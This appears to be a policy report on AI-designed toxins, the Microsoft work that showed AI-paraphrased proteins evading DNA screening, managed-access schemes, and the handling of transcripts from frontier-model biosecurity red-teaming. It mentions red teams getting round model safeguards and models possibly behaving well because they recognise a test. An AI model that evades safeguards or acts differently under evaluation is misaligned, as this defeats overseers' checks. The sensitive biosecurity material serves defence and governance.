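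Finding VX is good evidence that the program was searching in the right area, but much weaker evidence that the molecules ranked above VX are more toxic. The top of such a list is also suspect because a program that scores a huge number of candidates and keeps the highest tends to keep those whose scores are too high by mistake. The critics are probably right that the number 40,000 exaggerated the danger, but they have less of an answer to the paper's main point, which was how little effort the search took.

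### The hazard of an untested file

If only one molecule in a thousand is as toxic as the program predicted, the file contains 40 real poisons among its 40,000 molecules. Only those 40 are information hazards in Bostrom's sense, but the whole file needs protecting because the holder can't tell which they are. A thief would have to make and test the molecules to find out, and the critics expect most attempts to fail at that stage.

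How much a thief would gain also depends on how easily others could produce the same list. The team wrote that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them, and Urbina thought someone with the right skills could build a similar system in a weekend. If he is right, stealing the file would save such a person about a weekend of work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug design, treats the ease of redirecting the tool as a greater hazard than the particular structures. On this view, the most hazardous thing the team produced was the finding that such molecules could be generated this way, which they published deliberately.

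The list would be more useful to a capable chemist who can't build such a system, the kind of reader Ekins had in mind when he turned down the White House. So the file is hazardous even before anyone has tested it, though much less so than a single confirmed design. Choosing the best candidates, working out how to make them or testing one would each make it more dangerous. Ekins and Urbina kept the hazard low mainly by doing no further work on the list, and secondarily by encrypting it.

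Better software could one day sort the real poisons from the failures, however, and the two men can't prevent that.

Using any toxic chemical as a weapon breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention, however new the molecule is. Ekins reports that all the compounds fall within the treaty's existing lists of controlled chemicals. Somebody presumably had to go back to the output to establish this. That is a reasonable use of a restricted file because it resolves a safety question without identifying the worst molecules.

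Keeping the list for an emergency is harder to defend. Investigators could use it to recognise a new poison only if they knew that the list existed and whom to call, and if Urbina's computer still worked.

### Ten recommendations

The four authors later published ten recommendations for preventing AI from creating chemical threats. Four are about people: learn from the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a code of conduct for chemists; seek advice from AI ethics institutes; give computing students more ethical training; and teach company scientists to recognise dual-use risks. Another four are about controlling the tools: keep a human involved, put users on a waiting list, offer models through an API (which lets people send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it) and train models on data that stays encrypted. The last two are to state the potential for misuse in publications and to limit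 access to tools and expertise through regulation.

Some of this was already happening elsewhere. The idea in the MegaSyn paper came from OpenAI, which had used a waiting list and an API for its language model GPT-3. Brackmann and colleagues note that some universities require people to sign a code of conduct, though they don't connect this with the experiment.

Drug design researchers have followed the recommendations unevenly. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 paper on a new molecule generator, states that the same method could produce toxic compounds and promises toxicity filters and an API. But it also promises to release the trained model, and an API gives little control over a model that people can download. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) looks at restricting the data instead.

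In the commentary, the authors promised to restrict any version of their models that outsiders could use, or to provide it through an API. At the time, they had licensed MegaSyn to nobody. By 2024 Ekins was describing a business that licensed a suite of tools for designing molecules, but he didn't explain in his slides how it checks customers. The commentary also suggested a hotline for reporting people who develop toxic molecules, but this isn't among the ten recommendations.

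Regulation has made the least progress, and the White House policy of July 2026 generally leaves computer work like this alone.

In a later set of slides, Ekins asked whether the work should have happened at all. He now advises researchers to weigh benefits and risks and plan whether and how to share data on toxins before they start. His own team made those decisions after it had generated the list.

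Ekins soon faced the same problem with tests of language models. In 2022 an organisation asked the company what risks a model posed in a particular field and which questions would measure them. Ekins left the organisation's name and the field out of his slides and warned that such tests might also have unintended consequences.

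## The Paraphrase Project: restricted access to AI-designed toxin data

The MegaSyn team kept its list of molecules on its own computer and refused requests for it. In 2023, a team led by Microsoft also used AI to design versions of toxins. The team first had to help fix the weakness the designs had exposed, and eventually placed its data with an outside organisation that can share them with vetted scientists.

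### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

Many toxins are proteins. A scientist who designs a new protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a DNA manufacturer. Manufacturers check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with known hazards. James Diggans, who set up the biosecurity programme at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, said on a Microsoft podcast that the industry has accepted this responsibility since at least 2010.

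In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that screening software no longer recognised it. The team calls this paraphrasing. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of ricin, a poison from castor beans. Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, ran these versions through their screening software, which missed them. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's web page about the work, dates the first report to October 27, 2023.

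Horvitz and Wittmann quietly showed the report to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In software security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix because they don't yet know about it. The team then set up a group modelled on a computer emergency response team, which handles newly discovered software flaws.

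According to Wittmann, all the major screening platforms had a fix within two weeks. But that fix had only been shown to work on ricin. To see whether it worked on other proteins, the team expanded the study to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and ten viral proteins. The team produced more than 70,000 designs and used them to test four screening tools. The confidential phase lasted ten months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

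Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* first made the flaw public in December 2024. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the full account, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* on October 2, 2025.

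### What the patches achieved

The original tools varied widely. Wittmann said some flagged barely any of the designs most likely to work as toxins. After the updates, an average of 3% of potentially dangerous sequences still got past the four tools, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*.

Other figures in the press look much worse. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that the updates raised average detection to only 72%, though the tools caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. The figures probably differ because the 3% covers only the designs most likely to keep their function. The "up to 100%" in the title refers to ricin variants screened before the software was updated.

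The team made none of the proteins. It used software to predict which designs would fold into roughly the same shape as the original. A similar shape is a reasonable guide to function but doesn't prove it. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing a useful amount of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs may be impractical to make.

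This was also the main criticism of MegaSyn, but it is less serious here because the Microsoft team's central claim was that the software missed the designs, and the team could test that directly by running the software. The study is strong evidence of a gap in screening but much weaker evidence that anyone could have used the gap to obtain a working toxin.

The patches have held up so far. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) reported a harder test of the same four tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both functions and escapes the updated screening. But they expect such screening to become less effective as design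 tools improve. Adam Clore of Integrated DNA Technologies, a co-author of both studies, called the situation "something of an arms race" in HotHardware's *Researchers Warn AI Can Design Zero-Day Biology Threats With Deadly Toxins*.

### Coordinated disclosure and its limits in biology

The team took its procedure from software security, where it is called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw first tells the people who can fix it, and tells the public only after it is fixed or a deadline passes. The deadline pressures companies that would rather ignore the problem. Once most users have installed the fix, publishing the details does little harm and helps other engineers avoid the same mistake.

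Even in software, the practice causes disputes. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author who is technical lead at the biosecurity non-profit IBBIS, mentioned researchers at the hacker conference DEF CON who complain that they were mistreated after trying to report pacemaker flaws responsibly. She thinks there is even less agreement in biology about how to handle hazardous information.

The screening flaw suited the method unusually well because the few organisations that could fix it were easy to find and wanted to help. They could also change their software in days and send the new version to customers. In the botulinum case, a fix would have meant developing a new drug if the stockpiled antitoxins had failed.

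Most biological weaknesses are more like the botulinum case. The human body can't be patched like software, so if an AI model designed a toxin that no existing treatment could counter, developing and distributing a treatment might take years. A fixed deadline for publication would make the details public before anyone had a defence. It would still make sense to tell the few people who could work on a treatment, but publishing the details might never become safe.

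The Paraphrase Project's fix was also incomplete. Ticong notes that some DNA suppliers don't screen orders at all, so an update to screening software doesn't affect them. A 2024 US government framework was meant to steer federal research money towards suppliers that screen, but Diggans said in October 2025 that the government was rewriting it. He also explained that the team had found a way to disguise almost any hazardous protein, so adding a fixed set of new items to the companies' lists would not be enough.

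For these reasons, the team did not follow the software disclosure model all the way to full publication. Software researchers can often publish the full details of a flaw after it is fixed, but the Microsoft team was still withholding some of its data and code in October 2025, more than a year after it had told the industry about the patches.

Testers of AI models also have to ask whether anyone can fix the problem that a hazardous trajectory reveals. If it shows a gap in DNA screening, they know whom to tell and can expect a repair. But there may be no one who can fix the problem if the trajectory contains a plausible design for a new toxin, and the record may then need protection for as long as the design would be useful to an attacker.

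### The access scheme

Deciding what to publish took much longer than repairing the software. Wittmann recalled that the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent a year and a half to two years working out how to release the information. Government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave conflicting advice. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others warned that the details would help attackers.

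The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that *Science* rejected the team's first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz says only that the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld.

The solution was managed access, which gives restricted material only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organization outside Microsoft, runs the scheme. The team decided what to restrict by considering how much each item would add to what a person could already do with open tools. Alexanian said this comparison let the team release more, and the *Science* paper contains much information that the preprint left out.

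She described three tiers for the rest. One contains the redesigned protein sequences. The next contains the sequences together with a record of whether the screening software flagged them. The team considered this combination more hazardous, since it shows which designs got through. The last contains the code, which would save an attacker the work of assembling the tools. (Microsoft's written summary divides the material slightly differently and includes a tier of low-risk summaries.)

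The middle tier matters for AI test records because it shows that an evaluator's results can make a design more dangerous. A developer that stored a model's outputs securely but kept the scores in an ordinary spreadsheet would leave the more sensitive data unprotected.

An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian said the system's designers considered what should disqualify a person rather than what should qualify them, and borrowed from the checks that DNA companies make on customers. Applicants should qualify fairly easily if they have a reason to use the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS promises to give rejected applicants its reasons and to let them reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement specific to the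 material, with non-disclosure terms, before they receive it.

IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage, distribution and reviews indefinitely, copying the arrangement behind Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. This is far more long-term planning than the MegaSyn list received, but in its description Microsoft doesn't explain who decides that a risk has subsided or how often anyone has to check.

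The arrangement has other gaps. A non-disclosure agreement can deter an honest scientist from passing on a file, but it can't recover the file once it has leaked, and each approval creates another copy. Microsoft's description also doesn't mention export-control law, which prevented agreement on a way to distribute the H5N1 papers in 2012.

AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) calls IBBIS a neutral third party. It is more independent than Arnon or Ekins, who each controlled access to their own findings. But Alexanian works for IBBIS and co-wrote the study, and Microsoft's endowment pays for the scheme. A scientist who doubts the results therefore has to request the data from an organisation connected to the study, although none of this suggests that the committee has treated anyone unfairly.

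Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many requests the committee has granted or refused, which would show whether access is as easy as Alexanian hoped. The scheme was still in use in July 2026, when the follow-up study withheld its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directed readers to IBBIS. In October 2025, Alexanian said that IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with other groups that held hazardous data.

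Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, had already held a workshop on the benefits and risks of disseminating computational biology research, and published its proceedings in 2025. Horvitz says his team took part in the workshop.

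### Reproducibility, fairness and priorities

The reviewers' complaint about reproducibility has been only partly resolved. Horvitz told The Tech that the team wanted to prevent bad actors from replicating the designs, and he says approved scientists can still repeat the work. They can do so only if enough of them apply and are given access. Several organisations ran or studied the original tests, which is reassuring, but the people who had seen the full data were largely the study's own authors. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and the screening developers Battelle, RTX BBN and Aclid.

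Fairness is a problem for any scheme that relies on institutional reputation. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It warns that measures of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions. Scientists at new or poorly funded organisations, especially in the Global South, find it harder to prove who they are. Its interviewees recommended flexible criteria and human reviewers instead of automatic checks. IBBIS takes the same approach in being willing to accept an explanation in place of an affiliation, but only data on who applies and who gets in could show whether this works.

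Other critics think the project focused on the wrong problem. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told reporters that too much attention to software flaws could distract from a larger danger, secret state weapons programmes. A state laboratory might not need to order DNA from a commercial supplier, so better screening would do little to stop it. The Microsoft team never claimed to address that threat, and its work is more relevant to individuals and small groups that depend on suppliers.

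Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that DNA screening can remain dependable and told reporters that people should start looking for other barriers. The project's members partly agree. Diggans said he was relieved to hear Wittmann say that DNA companies should not be the only defence. Alexanian still sees production as a good place for safeguards, because a biological design can't hurt anyone until someone makes it.

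They disagree more with Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who has long worked with NTI and wants protections inside the design tools. Wittmann prefers controls on the wider system, including customers and suppliers. He argued that a person can look at a picture and decide that an image generator should not have made it, but a protein sequence has no such obvious sign, and the same ability serves good and bad designs. Only 3% of biological design tools had any safeguards in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, which also cites an investigation that rated 13 tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source.

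That last figure weakens the case for restricting the Paraphrase data, since the team used open-source tools and a skilled person could repeat much of the work. Alexanian claims only that releasing the material might make an attacker's work easier, which is a modest case for the restrictions. It resembles the argument that a thief who stole the MegaSyn list would save a weekend. But the Paraphrase data also include test results, which would be harder to reproduce than the designs because an attacker would need access to the screening software.

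### Proposals from 2026

Carter and Butchello apply managed access to the design tools. They interviewed six developers and funders about existing practice, then 15 people about the proposal, and held a workshop in September 2025. Their framework assigns each tool one of four risk levels and distinguishes giving people the full model from letting them use it through an API. The full model includes the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns during training).

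| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model trained on many forms of life, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
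| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The rules are looser for an API because the developer can monitor requests and cut off a user. Someone who has the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back. Carter and Butchello also argue that an API can be fairer than open release, because many scientists lack the computers or expertise to run a large model themselves.

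The checks get stricter with each level. A basic check covers an affiliation and either an email address or a phone number. The next involves a phone or video call or an identity document, plus evidence, such as publications, that the person belongs to the scientific community. For the most restricted access, the developer also looks at grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows about the project. Even these checks are less strict than those DNA companies make on hazardous orders, which often require a biosafety officer's signature.

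Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no accepted method exists for sorting tools into levels and that many developers have neither the expertise nor the money for a full risk assessment. Small laboratories with high staff turnover may struggle to keep up even simple checks for years. Shared platforms could take over this work, much as IBBIS did for Microsoft.

Other proposals focus on the data that developers use to train biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that computing power and code are now so widely available that controlling new pathogen data may be one of the most effective ways to limit dangerous capabilities. Writing for NTI in early 2026, Yassif also favours controls on future data. She thinks trying to redact data already on the internet would probably fail and could harm medical research and public health. Most of the data that future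 models will need don't exist yet, so the people who produce the data can still decide who gets access.

Before they run a test, AI developers can set the rules for access to its records, instead of working them out afterwards as the Microsoft team did.

Yassif leaves open how much data to restrict. Controls limited to human pathogens might miss something important, but broader ones would affect far more scientists. Researchers already accept some conditions on access to data. GISAID, a database of influenza genomes and other virus data, requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes a pilot programme for access to US federal biological data and a single tiered agreement to replace the incompatible ones that agencies use now.

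An outbreak would be the hardest test of these proposals. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about a plan by Bloomfield and colleagues to assign biological data to security levels. In the first weeks of an epidemic, laboratories around the world need data on the new pathogen quickly, and many of them will never have applied for access. If a committee needs weeks to approve each laboratory, the delay could lead to deaths. A scheme for pathogen data would therefore need an emergency procedure much faster than any the Paraphrase data have required.

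## Who holds and reads the records when a new model is tested

IBBIS has publicly explained how it decides who may see the Paraphrase data, but no AI developer appears to have done the same for the trajectories of its biology tests. Outsiders have to infer developers' practice from documents written for other purposes, such as a tester's statement of principles, industry guidance and proposals for giving evaluators more access to models. These documents contain a fair amount about confidentiality but almost nothing about what happens to the records after a test.

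### Tests inside the developer

When a developer tests its own model, the prompts, answers and scores normally stay on its own systems. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, described more than 150 hours of biological red-teaming with outside specialists. It wanted to turn their knowledge into automated tests, and warned that the information was likely to be sensitive and would need strong security.

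*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a developer might tell an outside evaluator about its internal tests into three levels. At the lowest level, the developer only makes assertions. OpenAI did this for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own. At the middle level, the developer describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. The developer shares red-teaming transcripts and full internal reports only at the highest level.

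By default, then, only the developer's own staff read its transcripts. It is hard to find out which staff, because Charnock and colleagues also put a company's rules on employee access at the highest level of disclosure. The likely readers are the people who ran the test, the team that builds safeguards and whoever decides whether to release the model. All of them must keep company secrets under their employment terms. A company can add stricter rules for hazardous files, but the public can't tell whether it has.

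The developer probably holds the most hazardous collection of records, since its staff can test a version without safeguards whenever they like. Outside evaluators get much less time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week.

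### Tests by contracted experts

Developers hire specialists for subjects their own staff don't know well. Amazon, for example, had Nemesys Insights test its Nova models on radiological and nuclear material. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Nemesys began with human red-teaming, then evaluated answers to set prompts and ran controlled studies (also called uplift studies). The paper's description of this work doesn't cover who kept the answers.

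SecureBio, the main developer of *ABC-Bench*, has published the rules it follows when it tests a model before release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks to itself. It runs other private tasks for developers but doesn't give them the solutions or the scoring information. It reports only overall statistics, so that nobody can train a model to answer particular questions. Developers may not train on any part of the tests.

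SecureBio also decides what is too hazardous to publish. It withholds material that advisers from universities, civil society and government consider dangerous, as well as anything in the BioTIER refusal set, a collection of biological content that models should refuse to provide. The developer sees the report early and can point out confidential business information, but can't remove a bad result. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

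Under this arrangement, a developer whose servers run the model can normally see the questions and answers, while the marking stays with SecureBio. Keeping the marking from the developer is sensible, because a grader's correction or a list of successful designs can add a lot to the danger. But SecureBio doesn't explain how a private question stays private when the model answering it runs on the developer's servers, and its principles set no date by which either side must delete anything.

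The industry's guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (August 2025), also has no provision for returning or destroying files after an assessment. Under this guidance, outside assessors should follow strict data-handling protocols, honour confidentiality agreements and control access to what they receive. They should show that they can do this before they get anything sensitive, and developers should give them only the minimum they need.

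Individual contracts may well have one, but they are private. Even prominent specialists, such as the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, test models under confidentiality agreements. No agreement can erase what an expert remembers. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Evaluators could carry a dangerous idea in the same way.

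Much of the guidance is meant to protect the developer's property from the tester. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They list seven security risks of outside access, most of which concern someone stealing, copying or altering the model, or getting around its safeguards. A leaked transcript would count as accidental exposure, but the list has no separate category for hazardous answers. Charnock and colleagues discuss such answers and suggest that developers redact sensitive details that aren't central to the results, restrict high-risk reports to evaluators with strong security and use non-disclosure agreements.

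### Tests by government bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national-security information in their tests. A prompt that draws on secret intelligence can be more sensitive than the model's answer, so a government tester may be unable to show the model's developer the full transcript.

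UK AISI shares some results with the companies whose models it tests. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star in Malaysia, describes how the institute's red team looks for ways around a model's safeguards and then tells the company what it found. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said the companies try to fix the problem and report back. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both work this way with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies must therefore receive enough detail to reproduce a weakness, which may include the prompts that worked.

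The other readers are inside government. UK AISI shares research findings with the rest of the British government, the US government, national-security partners and a network of similar institutes. This description doesn't specify whether a finding is a one-line conclusion or a folder of transcripts, and it doesn't cover retention or deletion. Hurel and colleagues left government bodies out of their study, so their framework doesn't answer these questions either.

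Journalists and researchers, like officials, sometimes have to withhold information. The Times agreed not to name an AI system that had given instructions for making a lethal mixture, and Ackerman and colleagues took a similar precaution by leaving their model unnamed. Public bodies also have to consider freedom-of-information requests, through which NPR obtained the botulinum correspondence. A national security exemption would probably protect the most dangerous parts of a transcript, but perhaps not the emails about it.

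### Storage and access controls

Encryption makes a file unreadable without a key, so it protects records on a lost laptop, a discarded disk or a hacked storage server unless the thief also gets the key. Keeping hazardous records apart from ordinary test results limits the damage from a mistake. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report about a contractor that left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone. The folder listed websites, and there is no sign that anyone misused it, but the same settings would have exposed a folder of transcripts.

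Encryption does little against an intruder who logs in as an authorised reader. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen the digital tokens that connected a supplier's chatbot to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and had used them to take large volumes of customer data. A short list of named readers reduces the number of logins an attacker could use and stops other staff from reading the records out of curiosity. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving each evaluator only the access their role requires, through temporary accounts that expire automatically. Otherwise a login can still work after the contract ends, when the evaluator may no longer notice someone else using it.

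Approved readers can still share their copies. In 2023, Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The surest defence is not to hand out copies. Charnock and colleagues mention document review rooms, where an evaluator reads on site, sometimes with an escort. But a reader can still memorise a key step, and experts with busy laboratories may not want to travel for every file.

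An access log records who opened a file and what they did with it. It makes copying riskier for a trusted reader and narrows the search after a leak, but it can't prevent copying. Someone other than the readers has to check the log, and the readers must not be able to edit it. The log also needs protection, because file names and search terms can reveal what a record is about.

Backups protect the evidence against a broken disk or an attacker who destroys files, but they make deletion much harder. Copies can survive in nightly backups, in a grader's downloads folder or in the logs of the service that ran the model. One remedy is to encrypt each record with its own key. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in old backups, but anything a reader saved after opening the file stays readable.

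Developers also have to keep the records out of their training data. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024) warns that models trained on unrestricted data might learn and reproduce dangerous information about pathogens. A trajectory is riskier to train on than most such data because it is already written as a question followed by a good answer. Training on trajectories would also spoil the test, since the next model might remember what to write.

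A complete ban on training would be wasteful, however, because the people who train a model to refuse, or who build a filter for its answers, need examples of what it should refuse. Their datasets are then further copies to protect. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, or EBRC (2024), advised the US government to consider the information hazards of developing and distributing datasets for red-teaming.

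Thieves might also want the records for training. UK AISI found that filtering hazardous data out of the training set was an effective safeguard for openly available protein models, but that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) might undo it. If the same is true of language models, a stolen archive of trajectories could supply those examples.

To catch leaks, SecureBio adds canary strings to its tests. A canary string is a long random code that appears nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. A tester can search the web for the code or check whether a model can recite it. These checks miss material copied without the code, such as a screenshot or a single answer. Anyone who knows the code could also use it to find leaked files, so a widely known code is better suited to marking test questions than the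 most dangerous answers. A holder can instead put a different secret marker in each reader's copy to show whose copy leaked.

### Review by people and by models

A model can sort thousands of trajectories without exposing their contents to more people, whereas each expert who reviews one learns what is in it.

Anthropic already reviews some of its users' conversations this way. It runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. At one point the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A further automated step summarises several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that these conversations were harmless.

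A test archive is harder to sort because testers write their prompts to be dangerous, so nearly every file looks dangerous. Some of Anthropic's own red-teamers used hostile prompts without knowing that the nuclear classifier was running. It correctly flagged them, but those flags would not help sort the red-teamers' transcripts. A reviewer of biology records has to separate new ideas from textbook material, and Anthropic's results don't show whether a model can do that.

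Using an AI model to review transcripts can also expose hazardous information. An evaluator who sends transcripts to another company's model puts a copy on that company's servers. The model's summaries can be hazardous too, because a good summary of a dangerous plan keeps its essential steps.

Human experts are better placed to recognise something new, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that few people have both knowledge of a field and skill in testing models. It makes sense to save their time for the difficult files, since reading a refusal like those in *ABC-Bench* doesn't require a virologist.

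Dividing a file among several experts, so that none sees the whole, would reduce the harm one disloyal reader could do. But a hazard can come from combining published facts, and experts who each see only a harmless piece might miss it, so at least one person has to read a suspicious plan from beginning to end.

### Keeping the records or deleting them

Transcripts are worth keeping mainly because they can show why a team scored as it did. RAND (2024) asked teams of researchers to play hostile groups planning a biological attack. All the teams had internet access, and some, chosen at random, also had a language model. Experts scored each team's plan, and RAND used the chat records alongside the scores to judge whether the models of summer 2023 made an attack more feasible. Without the chat records, a good plan from a team with a model could have been due to the model's help or the team's own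 skill.

Low scores need checking as well. Charnock and colleagues point out that full transcripts can show whether a model lacked an ability or the testers failed to draw it out. Transcripts can also show if a developer reported only results obtained with safeguards switched on, and they help show whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test.

Running the test again is a poor substitute for keeping the original answers. A model can answer the same question differently each time, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, and the version the developer tested may no longer be available. A deleted answer therefore usually can't be recovered. Deletion protects the public from misuse of the answer, but it also prevents anyone who doubts the developer's report from checking it against what the model wrote.

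Engineers also need the records to see how a tester got past a safeguard, so that they can fix it. Auditors would examine the records too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors who study a company's non-public information and publish only their conclusions, as auditors do in other industries. If the company has kept only scores, an auditor can check little more than whether they were calculated correctly.

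One argument for deleting the records is that nobody can steal a file that no longer exists. Any storage control can fail, and controls protect least against insiders, who already have access. Aldrich Ames and Bruce Ivins both had legitimate access to what they misused. The risk also grows the longer the records are kept, because the company may change owners, or a new team may find an old archive and regard it as useful training data. Later tools may also make it easier to tell which of the old answers would work.

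A record is most useful in the months around a model's release, when people are checking the claims and repairing the safeguards, but the chance of a leak keeps growing for as long as the file exists. That favours keeping full transcripts for a fixed period and then deleting them unless someone gives a specific reason not to. Where a law sets a minimum retention period, the holder must keep them for at least that long.

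The most dangerous files to keep are those with a plausible new design that nobody can yet counter, but they are also the ones a scientist working on a treatment would most want to see. A developer has little use for such a design after the test, so a public laboratory with cleared staff may be a better place for it than the company's archive. But moving the file leaves two copies unless the developer deletes its own.

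### Keeping scores and summaries

A holder can also delete or lock away the text and keep the numbers. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software that screens genomes designed by AI agents, shows how to automate part of this. Its public red-teaming results include counts of attacks by category. A program checks that the released data contain only scores, gene symbols and vectors (lists of numbers that a model computes from a sequence), and no biological sequences.

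A program can find genetic sequences in the records because they have a recognisable format. A dangerous hint in prose is harder to find because it may be an ordinary sentence in a grader's comments, so someone still has to read the comments before they go into a summary.

*BioDisclose* (2026), a safety benchmark for biomedical questions, keeps its unredacted high-risk prompts and complete high-severity answers out of public repositories. Researchers who want them for an audit or a replication should state their purpose, institution and plan for handling the data, and agree not to share the material or use it to make a model more capable. They may receive only as much as their project needs.

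Restricting access to the text preserves much more information than deleting it and keeping only scores or summaries. Nobody can mark an answer again from its score, so an error in the marking scheme becomes permanent. A summary can also hide a lone expert's dissent, as the bacterial pilot's rule on outlying scores could. If a developer kept its harmless transcripts in full and reduced only the hazardous ones to scores, a later checker would lack the files behind the most serious claims.

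### Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency

The United States treats information about nuclear weapons very differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the secrecy of the wartime Manhattan Project and was the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. Its 1954 successor covers Restricted Data, which the encyclopedia article *Born secret* describes as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on making special nuclear material, or on using that material to produce energy. Such data are restricted without an official having to examine them first, which is why people call them "born secret". They stay restricted unless the government removes them from the category.

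An AI model's answer might fall under the "born secret" doctrine. *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues that a developer could well be liable for an output that explains how to build a nuclear bomb, even if the model assembled it from public sources. It adds that officials who suspected a disclosure could use a subpoena to examine the model's outputs. The paper relies on *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case before a final ruling, which makes the prediction less certain. The Energy Department has acknowledged that the doctrine is very controversial.

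The doctrine makes testing awkward for a private company, because an employee who asked a model the right questions might create a secret they had no clearance to read. Anthropic avoided the problem by having the government ask the questions. In April 2024, the company began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Axios reported the tests that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). A month earlier, the president had directed the Energy Department in a memorandum to develop its own capacity for such testing, including tests that use Restricted Data.

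Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that the company had placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment. She said the NNSA had since tested successive versions in its own secure cloud and sent feedback. The most sensitive records therefore originated with the government.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic wanted to build a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear conversations between users and Claude. The NNSA couldn't hand over classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They divided the material as follows.

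| Material | Who held it | What the other side received |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming sessions with Claude | NNSA, in a secure environment | Feedback |
| Classified nuclear information | NNSA | A list of warning signs, written so that Anthropic's staff could read it, and some example prompts |
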